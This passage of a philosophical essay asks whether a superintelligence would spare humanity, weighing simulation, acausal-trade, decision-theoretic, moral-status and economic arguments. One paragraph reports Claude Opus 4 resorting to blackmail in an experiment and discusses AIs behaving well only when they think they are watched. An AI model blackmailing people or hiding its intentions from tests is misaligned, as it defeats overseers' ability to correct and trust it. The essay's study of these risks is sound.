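4. The expected gain from better treatment exceeds what it gives up by sparing humans.

If B is what good treatment by a stronger mind would be worth to the AI, c is what it gives up by sparing humans, and Δ (delta) is how much more likely sparing them makes the good treatment, the last premise amounts to

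ΔB > c

The product ΔB is part of V in the inequality V + E > R + pL. If sparing humans took a billionth of the AI's resources, and B were as valuable to it as everything it owned, Δ would only have to be greater than one in a billion. Many people distrust the argument because such a small Δ seems to be enough.

The distrust is partly justified, because Δ is a difference between two probabilities. Suppose the AI sees a two-in-a-million chance of meeting a mind that punishes the destruction of weaker species, and a three-in-a-million chance of meeting one that prefers to deal with AIs that clear their planets efficiently. Then Δ is negative, and by this argument the AI should kill everyone. When both chances are tiny and hardly anyone can estimate them, even the sign of Δ is uncertain.

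An open letter to a future superintelligence, which circulated online in 2023, suggests that the stronger minds might be people who built a computer simulation to test the AI's intentions and are running the AI inside it. The letter draws on Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003. In outline, if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their past, most minds that seem to live in that past are simulated. If there were 999 simulations of the present century for every real one, an AI that could not tell them apart should think it 99.9% likely that it was in a simulation. The letter promises that if its writers ever have power over a simulated superintelligence that treated humanity with respect, they will treat it kindly, though it admits that they can't promise this on everyone's behalf.

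Extraterrestrials are another possibility. They might have received old radio signals from Earth, which would let them tell whether the humans they met were survivors or replacements the AI had made after killing the originals. They might even share a distant biological ancestor with humans, if life spread between planets. The letter also mentions the AI's own offspring. Because nothing travels faster than light, a superintelligence spread across many stars could not fully control its distant parts, so it might want to establish the principle that agents do not destroy their creators.

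The last suggestion seems weak. An AI that could build agents reliably would give them the right goals instead of setting them an example, and an agent with the wrong goals would have no particular reason to follow that example. As for aliens, the AI may have to wait millions of years to meet any, while the resources are available now.

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much less often in the runs of Lynch's experiment where it said it was being tested, which is a little evidence that suspecting a test goes along with better behaviour. But an AI that behaves well when it thinks it is being watched may stop when it thinks it isn't. Teaching an AI that its world could be a test also gives it a reason to hide its intentions until it is sure the world is real, which would make real tests less informative. The AI also has to guess what the test is for, and simulators who wanted to study extinction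 would not reward it for preventing one.

Another problem with the contract is that a mind that knew it was the strongest there would ever be could break it safely. The next strongest mind, foreseeing this, would expect no protection from the strongest, though it might still behave well if a stronger mind were watching. The same reasoning could apply down the whole chain and make the contract collapse. Ignorance prevents this, since no mind can easily prove that nothing stronger exists anywhere. However, a more intelligent AI might be better at estimating the odds, and so harder to deter.

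Protection also might not mean a good life. A superintelligence that wanted only to show that it had not exterminated anyone could keep a few thousand humans in an enclosure. Some readers of the letter worried that such appeals might replace extinction with lives not worth living.

If the contract protects every weaker species, the AI must spare humans however they have treated weaker minds. Good's rule matters only if the contract protects just those who have kept it themselves. Humans would then have to stop abusing animals and, perhaps, AI systems, or a stronger mind could treat them as having broken the contract first. Given humanity's present record, invoking such a contract would be fairly dangerous.

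### The cosmic host

Bostrom takes this idea much further in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The "cosmic host" is his term for the powers whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They could include distant advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation, or a god. He thinks such a host may well exist, because the universe is vast and possibly infinite, and because the simulation hypothesis and many religions each suggest one. Its members could have settled on norms for how minds should behave, much as people in a society do.

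Bostrom concludes that the builders of AI may have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that respects the host's norms and becomes a good cosmic citizen. Insisting that human values win everywhere could be unwise, and rather arrogant for newcomers weaker than the established powers.

The Meta-Golden Rule is less comfortable if it also means that humans should defer to their superiors' norms. Norms that favour the weak would give humans a powerful protector, but if the norms favour whatever makes the best use of matter, deferring to them could mean accepting elimination. Humans might be able to predict some norms because many different minds have to live with them, and a ban on needless destruction is a plausible candidate. But the strong might agree on norms that serve only themselves, as empires often did in their treaties.

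The argument from superiors therefore works only if the superintelligence cares about its distant future, is unsure that it is the most powerful mind there is, and thinks that more powerful minds are more likely to punish cruelty to the weak than to reward it. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible could meet all these conditions. This is an advantage over the arguments from learning and gratitude, which assume that the machine already has fairly humane motives.

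### Choosing alike

The remaining link does not depend on an observer or a reward. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1983 and called it "superrationality". He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing.

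Hofstadter thought they should reason as follows. All the players are equally good at reasoning and have the same problem, so if it has a correct answer, they will all find it. Either everyone cooperates and gets $57 from nineteen pairings, or everyone defects and gets $19. The correct answer is therefore to cooperate. But fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. His friends evidently reasoned less alike than he had hoped.

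Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players aren't identical. If the other player makes the same choice as I do with probability r, then cooperating is worth 3r to me and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation treats my choice as evidence about the other player's, which some philosophers reject. They hold that I should count only what my choice causes, and it doesn't affect what the other player chooses.

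Vinge hinted at the same idea in 1993. He wrote that if people managed to follow Good's rule, that might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Suppose we give a 10% chance to the theory that intelligent beings generally come to protect weaker ones. Suppose also that humans have an 80% chance of becoming kind to animals if the theory is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Seeing humans become kind to animals should then raise our confidence in the theory from 10% to about 23%.

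But this evidence is easy to spoil. If people became kind to animals because they had read that it was a good sign for their own survival, their kindness would mainly show that they were afraid of AI, and it would be poor evidence of how a mind with nothing to fear behaves.

Hofstadter's players are also alike in a way that humans and a superintelligence aren't. Soares's *notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a whole person from the procedure that the person uses to make a decision. Someone might be unable to predict what you will draw on a blank page, but still know exactly what you will do in a simple, abstract problem, because your solution doesn't depend on details like your mood. So two very different minds could share a decision procedure. But when people decide how to treat a pig, they mostly seem to follow habit, taste and price rather than a procedure that a superintelligence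 might share.

Scott Alexander built an elaborate version of the argument in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay he published on 1 April 2018, which leaves some doubt about how seriously he meant it. It combines five ideas:

- In acausal trade, two agents that can predict each other strike a bargain without any contact. Each does its part because it expects the other to do the same only in that case.
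- In a values handshake, superintelligences with different goals agree to act as one agent with a compromise goal, weighted by how powerful each of them is, which saves them from fighting.
- In a counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average, so you would want to be that person even though you will regret it half the time.
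- According to a theory of the physicist Max Tegmark, every mathematically possible universe exists. There are then plenty of superintelligences to trade with.
- A powerful mind can run so many copies of a weaker one that the weaker one cannot tell whether it is a copy, and has a reason to do as the powerful mind wishes.

Together, these lead to a single alliance of all the superintelligences in all the possible universes. Its members would protect weak beings for the same reason that you would pay the $100. Before knowing whether they would be strong or weak, they would have wanted the strong to look after the weak. Alexander ends up with something close to God, because the alliance knows nearly everything, can do nearly anything, and follows rules much like morality.

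If each of the five ideas independently had a 50% chance of being both right and supportive of the argument, all five would hold about 3% of the time. For an AI that could spare humans using a billionth of its resources, a 3% chance would be reason enough. If each idea had one chance in a thousand, the combined chance would be one in a million billion, which is far too low. The weakest point may be the coin toss, because a superintelligence deciding about humans already knows that it turned out strong. It would keep the bargain only if it were the kind of mind that honours agreements it would have made before it knew.

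### Kindness to a rock

Soares accepts the kind of decision theory these arguments rely on but denies that it helps humans. An agent that follows logical decision theory chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that you will also take a second box, which always holds $1,000. A logical decision theorist takes only the first box. Soares points out that this pays if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, but the predictor's action must depend at least slightly on what you will do. If it filled the box without trying to predict you, you should take both boxes.

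The agent defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate anyway. People who were kind to every other mind, whatever it did, would be in the same position as the rock. To gain anything from the AI, they would have to understand its mind well enough to help it only if it would later keep its side of the bargain. Soares thinks anyone who understood a mind that well could probably build a friendly AI instead.

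He does allow an exception, and it supplies the payoff that Vinge found hard to articulate. Suppose 10% of those the AI deals with are rocks, and 90% are strong minds that will cooperate with it only if it would cooperate with both them and rocks. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the AI then does better by cooperating with rocks. If it cooperates with everyone, it gets 3 each time. If it exploits rocks, it gets 5 from each rock but only 1 from each strong mind, an average of 1.4.

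Most strong minds might not care about rocks. Suppose only a share g of all the AI's dealings are with strong minds that do, and a share f are with rocks. The AI gains 2 by exploiting a rock and loses 2 when a strong mind that cares stops cooperating with it, so it does better by being kind to rocks when g is greater than f. Soares notes that the shares have to reflect how much each party has to offer, not how many of them there are.

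He thinks the condition fails badly. He sees no special virtue in cooperating with something that will cooperate regardless, and he doubts that the stars are full of minds that punish others for not doing it. He also imagines an AI that cooperates selectively, with a password hidden in its code that only another superintelligence could find. It would cooperate with anyone able to read the password and betray humans, who could not, so its treatment of humans would be no evidence of how it would treat other superintelligences.

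However, the argument about shares depends on how much humans want. Soares considers a bargain for half of the universe reachable from Earth, and he is probably right that friendly aliens could not make up for a loss that large. But the people he is answering hope for much less, perhaps a few stars or galaxies. If humans asked only for the Earth and its sunlight, f would be tiny, and a few strong minds that cared about the weak could be enough. The password would also matter less if those minds objected to cruelty itself, rather than only taking it as a sign of untrustworthiness.

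Others, including the online writer Noosphere89, have disputed his conclusion. One reply is that the hope doesn't require logical decision theory. It may be enough that the AI would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, as many decision theories recommend, because it could then treat its own choices as evidence about what similar minds do in distant parts of the universe. But its choices would still be correlated with those of other powerful AIs, which may care little about one another's humans. It is also uncertain whether powerful AIs would reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that agents who do may do well by their own standards without gaining more resources, so they won't necessarily be the ones who end up with power.

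The 2023 letter contains what may be a better reply. If physics allows many branches of history, or if the AI is simply unsure which history it is in, humans may have kept control of AI in another history. Those humans would have a friendly superintelligence to help them predict what other AIs would do, which removes much of Soares's objection that people can't read a machine's mind. They could spend a little of their wealth on the goals of AIs that spare the humans in their own histories. If the AI gave this a 1% chance, and the reward were a thousandth of that civilisation's wealth, it could expect a hundred-thousandth of a civilisation's wealth in return for sparing people. That is ten thousand times the billionth it would give up.

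For this to work, the superior intelligence must value what happens in worlds it can never visit, and must believe that the surviving humans would keep their promise to make paperclips for it. Those humans would already be safe, and nobody could hold them to the promise. They could also never meet the machine or the people they were saving.

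## Whether equal moral value would protect humans

Good's rule asks people to be kind to weaker minds partly for what they may get in return. People who sincerely believed that all minds are equally valuable would not need that incentive. They might hope that a superior intelligence would come to share their belief and spare humans because of it. The belief can protect humans only if the intelligence holds it and acts on it, and if the belief favours keeping humans alive. On some assumptions, it counts against keeping them alive.

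### Owed kindness but not justice

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that justice does not apply between beings if the difference in their power is great enough. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that people have rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, only because the rules are useful, and that the rules stop being binding when they stop being useful. For example, nobody claims to own the air, since there is plenty for everyone, and survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them.

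Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks humans would owe them "gentle usage" but not justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. He adds that humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals.

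Next to a superintelligence, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures, who are also rational but are not protected by it. Humans could appeal only to the superintelligence's kindness. Hume thought people were naturally kind to some degree, but a machine might have no kindness at all. Even among humans, kindness has often failed. Hume writes that Europeans thought themselves so superior to Native Americans that they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He is more hopeful about women, who in his view could commonly use their charm to win a share of the rights that men denied them. His explanation is dated, but weak groups do sometimes win protection because some of the strong are attached to them.

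David Gauthier put the boundary of morality in a similar place. For him, moral rules are the terms that self-interested people would agree to because everyone gains from them. He accepted that animals, and people with severe disabilities from birth, fall outside this kind of morality. Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, points out that the agreement is hypothetical, so a being isn't excluded just because it can't expressly consent. On Gauthier's account, a being is included if others gain by cooperating with it. Humans would therefore not be included just because they can talk and sign contracts. Gauthier also forbids bargainers to better themselves by making the other side worse off, but this protects only those they want to cooperate with.

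Immanuel Kant's followers reply that rational agency is enough by itself. Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, not only humans, and that nobody may treat such a being merely as a tool, however weak it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Gauthier's self-interested bargainers with the Kantian tradition associated with John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, in which people want moral standards they can justify to each person. By that standard, a superintelligence would owe humans a justification for killing them. This would strongly protect humans from an agent that cared about justifying itself, but nothing in the argument makes a powerful agent care. Like Hume's creatures, humans could demand a justification and not get one.

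### Full moral status or a place on a scale

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. A superior intelligence might accept that humans have moral status but think that it has more.

In a 2009 article on human enhancement, the philosopher Allen Buchanan resisted the idea that beings with greater abilities would have a higher moral status than persons. He treats the moral status of a person as a threshold, which a being reaches if it can give reasons for its actions and answer for them. Being far better at this doesn't raise its status further. Most people already think this way about each other, since they don't believe a brilliant judge has a stronger right to live than a slow-witted clerk.

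Shelly Kagan disagrees. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain his view that moral status depends on psychological capacities and comes in degrees, and that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being of higher status. They call a being with superhuman status a "super-patient".

If a greater mind had 50 times the status of a human, saving it from 3 units of pain would count for 150 and saving a human from 100 units would count for 100, so its mild discomfort would take priority over human agony. On the threshold view, the comparison is 3 against 100, and the human comes first. Kagan's view still gives humans some status, as it does animals, but humans would lose many conflicts with such a mind.

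The threshold view is safer for humans only if they meet the threshold. Shulman and Bostrom find it a little suspicious to claim, without further argument, that human-sized minds are the best ones for moral status. A superintelligence might accept a threshold but set it higher, perhaps at the ability to act consistently on one's own principles. Buchanan's defenders could answer that the ability to give and answer for reasons marks a difference in kind. But children acquire this ability gradually, and a much greater mind might think that adults have it only some of the time. People have also tended to set the threshold so that it includes them and excludes animals such as pigs, and a stronger mind might likewise choose one that suits it.

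### Whether a more intelligent mind would agree

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, implies that a superintelligence need not care about equality at all. The philosopher Tim Mulgan connects the thesis with an older dispute in *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. He describes followers of Hume as believing that desires are beyond rational criticism, so that learning more about the world only helps an agent get what it already wants. Followers of Kant, as he describes them, think some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. (A reader objected that this is unfair to both philosophers. Hume could easily accept that someone who wants gin will lose interest in a glass on learning that it contains petrol.)

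*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. It claims that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both serve survival and growth, so stories about a brilliant machine with an absurd goal are highly unrealistic. This may be right about organisms, but it would not be reassuring if it were also true of machines. A mind whose values all served its own survival and growth would be much like the ones Omohundro warned about.

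*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, argues that any mind able to keep improving itself must recognise objective value and will therefore preserve humans. This is about the strongest possible claim that minds converge on the same values. Much of the essay's evidence comes from geometry, such as the fact that hexagonal cells divide up a surface with the least wall. A superintelligence would certainly know such facts, but it could know them without caring about humans.

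*Against Coercion* (2026) argues more carefully that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about them. It doesn't claim certainty, because nobody knows for sure what those truths are or how to discover them. It adds that a genuinely moral AI would adopt the true values whether or not its designers liked them.

On this view, human beliefs about moral equality make little difference. If the equal value of all minds is a truth that a superintelligence would discover, it would do so even if every human rejected the idea. If it isn't true, sincere human belief gives the superintelligence no reason to accept it. The belief could still matter by changing how people behave or what an AI learns from them, but its influence would then come from example or reciprocity rather than moral insight.

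Convergence could even be bad for humans. Mulgan points out that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe, a superintelligence might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and freely give up its earlier desires. The God might consider humans irrelevant, and Mulgan calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that the cosmic purpose would be friendly to them.

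Mulgan thinks this creates a problem for people who want to build a friendly superintelligence. To look after humans reliably, it would have to know first-hand what it is like to have goals and experiences, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant is right, its values would then converge with those of other rational agents, whatever those values turned out to be. A cruder machine's values might not converge in this way. Trying to build a friendly superintelligence could therefore produce one that eventually decided humans didn't matter, and people might be worse off than if nobody had tried.

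Agreement about what is right also doesn't guarantee action. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued against philosophers who thought that right and wrong are "the same to every rational being that considers them". He replied that knowing what virtue is differs from being willing to follow it, and that his opponents had to show what connects the two. Many Kantians would say that anyone who fully grasps that an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. But a superintelligence might lack that sort of understanding, as Bostrom argued, and still predict exactly which acts humans would condemn. Today's language models can explain why murder is wrong, but this is weak evidence about what they would do.

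In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors. They don't expect the same in return, because they think most possible minds would not value minds unlike themselves.

### A thousand digital minds for one human

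Even a superintelligence that accepted the equal value of all minds and acted on it might let humans die. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary".

Suppose the resources one human needs could instead support 1,000 digital minds, each with the same moral value as the human. An AI that maximises total value would lose 999 units of value by sparing the human. If it applied this reasoning to everyone, it would replace eight billion humans with eight trillion digital minds. In the inequality V + E > R + pL, V is 1 and R is 1,000. The AI still has a motive to take the human's resources, but the motive is now moral. Favouring humans somewhat would not change the result, because an AI that valued one human as much as 100 digital minds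 would still lose 900.

The figure of 1,000 is invented, but Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect a large ratio. They suggest that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. Digital minds might also live better. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution limited human pleasure and may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a fire but gains little from any single meal. The designers of a digital mind could ignore those limits. If each of the 120 had a life nine times as good as a human's, the ratio would pass 1,000.

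Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, should give everything to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) describes such utilitarians as treating people as interchangeable "containers" of value. If only the amount of value matters, it makes sense to replace one container that needs many resources with a thousand that need few.

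One premise of this argument is the human belief that all minds are equal. People who thought a human was worth more than 1,000 digital minds would disagree with the intelligence's calculation, but those who sincerely believed in equality would have to find another objection or accept the result.

Some people already seem willing to accept AIs replacing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans were "not the final form of intelligent life". They also cite a *New York Times* report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They reply that a superintelligence might not be conscious in the ways that matter, and probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with happy minds even if it was. This is a good reply to Page, but it might not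 stop an intelligence that adds up expected value from favouring digital minds over humans. If it thought there was even a 1% chance that 1,000 digital minds were conscious, their expected worth would be 10 times that of one human.

Equal treatment could also endanger humans under moral views other than utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays every citizen the same basic income. If eight trillion digital minds joined eight billion humans and the budget stayed the same, each payment would fall to 1/1,001 of its earlier size. The digital minds might survive on this, but the humans would starve. If the government instead gave the money to whoever would benefit most, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind before it bought a day for a human. With one vote each, the digital minds would also have nearly all the votes.

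*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, an online post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse two ways in which humans could lose. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or many might outweigh one human only because of their number. In the example of the 1,000 digital minds, none has a stronger claim than the human. Someone who thinks moral claims should be compared one pair at a time, as Scanlon does, need not accept that the 1,000 outweigh the human when their claims are added together.

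It also matters whether the 1,000 digital minds exist yet. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. If that is right, the intelligence wrongs nobody by failing to create digital minds, but it wrongs the human it kills to make room for them. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict version of this principle gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people would not accept. They think a weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight, may be more attractive. But once the digital minds exist, even the strict version stops protecting humans. Digital minds could appear very quickly, since copying a program might take only moments, while producing a baby takes nine months.

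Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. To a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it might be at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make total resources enormously larger than they are today. An intelligence that was unsure of its moral theory might accept the compromise in case it was wrong, but one that was sure would refuse. Torres mentions an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, so the 0.01% given to humans could instead support at least 10⁵⁴ digital lives.

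### Harming humans to protect others

In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) raise a similar possibility about extraterrestrials. They distinguish selfish civilisations from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. They suggest that people associate universalism with peace because humans are all fairly similar, so fighting makes nearly everyone worse off. But extraterrestrials that valued lives in general might decide that they could support more lives by destroying humanity and using its resources more efficiently.

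They also discuss extraterrestrials that value civilisations as such and would, all else being equal, want humanity to survive. But if these extraterrestrials saw humans expanding quickly and wiping out other species, they might expect humans to do the same to other civilisations later. If they doubted that humans would change, they might attack before humanity had spread and become harder to destroy. Suppose they thought there was a 1% chance that humans would eventually destroy 200 other civilisations. By that estimate, sparing humanity would save one civilisation but lead to the destruction of two others on average.

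In this case human behaviour could matter. If humans became gentler, and the extraterrestrials could see it, the 1% might fall below the 0.5% at which the two sides of the sum are equal. Baum and colleagues recommend that humans avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, and note that astronomers on other planets could detect greenhouse gases in the Earth's atmosphere. They also advise against denying environmental damage in messages to extraterrestrials, who might detect the lie. They give no probabilities for any of this and admit that nobody has evidence about what extraterrestrials would want. Still, some people have argued that humanity should not exist, or should be much smaller, for the good of the Earth's ecosystems, so an intelligent being could at least reason this way.

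### Ending humanity for its own good

An impartial intelligence could also decide that humans would be better off not existing. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and understands human minds better than humans do. It notices that people find it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that they implicitly value reducing suffering above increasing joy. It also finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise. They overlook this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to stay alive. Since nobody can suffer from never having existed, the intelligence concludes that it would be best if no more of these creatures came into being.

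This conclusion is a form of anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad. Metzinger presents the scenario as a thought experiment, not a prediction. The scenario doesn't require moral facts independent of human values, because the intelligence only works out what follows from values people already have. He concedes that the claim about suffering may be false, or that people could make it false, perhaps with new drugs, brain technology or help from the AI itself. But even if all humans became "vegan Buddhas", he writes, wild animals would still suffer. An intelligence that valued all minds equally would have to consider them too.

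Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. Torres reports that the philosopher David Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", which is voluntary, and rejects a "killing-extinction". Torres thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and so would see nothing bad in it if an AI convinced everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to remain childless. But Metzinger expects humans to declare war immediately on any superintelligence that proposed this. That war would give even a gentle superintelligence a reason to treat humans as a threat.

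In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. An AI that inferred people's values from their choices would never conclude that they were biased towards existence, because they choose to live. An AI that worked out what people would want if they were better informed might reach that conclusion, depending on how its builders told it to settle inconsistencies. Gloor also objects that Metzinger's scenario considers only happiness and suffering, and ignores people's life goals. He wants developers to aim for a compromise between different value systems, which would probably rule out ending humanity. This seems sensible, but it assumes that someone can still choose what the AI values.

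### Rights that do not yield to totals

The most direct reply to the 1,000-to-1 argument is that gains and losses don't determine whether killing is permissible. Robert Nozick challenged utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from every sacrifice that the theory seems to require everyone else to be sacrificed to it. He thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, an intelligence would first rule out every option that involves killing someone and then choose the best of the rest, so it would never weigh the 999 it could gain by killing the human.

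Giving humans and digital minds the same right not to be killed would keep the appeal of equality without requiring anyone to add up the value of lives. It would also mean that humans were not asking for a privilege. Shulman and Bostrom warn that defending special privileges for humans may look uncomfortably like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

However, a right not to be killed might not be enough, because an intelligence could respect it and still take nearly all the sunlight, which belongs to nobody. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to natural resources even if nobody's rights were violated. To survive, humans would also need a right to the things that keep them alive. If every digital mind had the same right, the intelligence would have to limit how many came into existence, or it would run out of resources to honour that right. Shulman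 and Bostrom think such limits could be acceptable. They argue that societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

Most people also allow exceptions to rights. Many think it is acceptable to kill an attacker to protect others, so the extraterrestrials who feared for other civilisations might claim that exception if they were confident enough of the danger. Some philosophers who believe in rights would override them to prevent a large enough disaster. If this exception applied only when one death would save a million lives, humans would be safe at a ratio of 1,000 to 1, but better computers could raise the ratio. Humans would be safest if the intelligence allowed no exception for large numbers, a stricter morality than most humans follow.

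Humans could not make a superintelligence believe in equal moral value just by believing in it themselves. But if an AI might learn some of its values from humans, it would be safer to teach it that every mind has the same right to live than that every mind adds the same amount to total value. Humans would then have to respect that right themselves, including for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom, however, expect economic pressure to delete obsolete digital minds very often and run more productive ones on the same hardware. A superintelligence could give the same reason for replacing humans with digital minds.

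## Whether humans could be worth what it costs to keep them

A company can delete an old program without disliking it, because a newer one would make better use of the same computer. If a superintelligence judged people this way, they would survive only as long as keeping them was worth more to it than any other use of their food, land and sunlight.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) tries to persuade an AI that humans would be worth the resources needed to keep them. It offers about forty arguments, mostly to a "young" AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. The 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence makes many of the same points more briefly. Turchin accepts that a superintelligence would think of all his arguments without help, but he wants the AI to read them before it does anything irreversible. He puts the chance that such a message would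 make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. That estimate is mainly about whether the message would persuade an AI. Whether the arguments are sound matters more, because a superintelligence would presumably act on a sound argument even if nobody had written it down.

### What trade guarantees

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. This law of comparative advantage is the usual reason for hoping that a superintelligence would find work for humans. Yudkowsky illustrates the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) with two imaginary countries that eat hot dogs in buns.

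| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, then swaps 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs. Both end up with 30 of each and do less work than they would without trade. This is possible because a hot dog takes as much work as 1.5 buns in Sylvania but 2.25 buns in Freedonia. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both countries, and here the rate is 2.

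The size of the gap in ability makes no difference to whether the Freedonians gain from trade. If they became a thousand times faster at both jobs, a hot dog would still take them as much work as 2.25 buns, so they would gain by buying hot dogs for 2 buns each.

But Ricardo's law says only that trade will leave Sylvania no worse off than it would be alone. This is reassuring as long as Sylvanians can survive alone, for which they need fields, water and sunlight. If Freedonia seized those, they no longer could. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully and left Native Americans their land. But the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners' labour would produce.

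People who have lost their land must live on wages, and no employer has to pay a worker more than it would cost to get the job done another way. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If a machine could do a person's job on 10 watts, the AI would pay that person at most 10 watts' worth of energy, a tenth of what they need to stay alive, even before counting the energy lost in growing food. The AI could run ten machines on the 100 watts the person needs. A person could therefore have a comparative advantage in a job and still not earn enough from it to survive.

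Humans could stop being worth their upkeep, as most horses did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. He thinks cows have lasted partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. He expects that an AI able to rearrange people's atoms into better trading partners would do that instead of trading with them.

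Turchin lists jobs that might suit humans, such as sorting rubbish, working in factories or serving as biological computers. Human bodies repair and reproduce themselves, and the brain does complicated work on very little energy. He admits that nanotechnology could sort rubbish more cheaply, and that an AI might need human workers only in its early days. After that they would be "a form of garbage", which the AI might leave in place because clearing it up would take more effort than the atoms were worth.

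On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Yudkowsky's essay, titled there *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, shows only that Ricardo's law doesn't force unfriendly AIs to trade, not that they would refuse. The reader argued that people would fight back if an AI tried to kill them, so the AI might lose less by paying them than by fighting them. Others replied that Yudkowsky expects an AI to develop nanotechnology that could kill everyone before they could respond. The two sides disagree about E, the effort of eliminating humans in the inequality V + E > R + pL. E depends on how powerful the AI is and what else it has to fear, which economics can't settle.

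The 2023 letter adds that an AI might want to protect markets in general, because seizing what humans own might make other AIs less willing to trust it or trade with it. A reader who replied in the role of an indifferent AI asked why other AIs would react that way. History gives this doubt some support, since colonial powers often kept their contracts with one another while taking land from weaker peoples. An AI would have more reason to hesitate if the same courts protected everyone's property, as in Salib and Goldstein's scheme of legal rights. But people who securely owned enough land could live on its crops or rent even if AIs had no use for their work, so the law, rather than their usefulness, would be protecting them.

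Humans might also offer something other than labour. The letter suggests that most people would willingly keep producing training data, and that if the AI gave humanity a few more centuries, people could build machines to look for ways humans might be valuable. An AI that worried about rivals might not want people to build such machines. Turchin offers to repay an AI for his atoms later, in paperclips or whatever else it wants, and says he has reasons to think he could. He also suggests that humanity could bargain with its ability to put a billion tonnes of matter out of the AI's reach, for instance by dropping an asteroid into the Sun. Since people who could steer asteroids would be dangerous, this seems more likely to make the AI fear humans than respect them.

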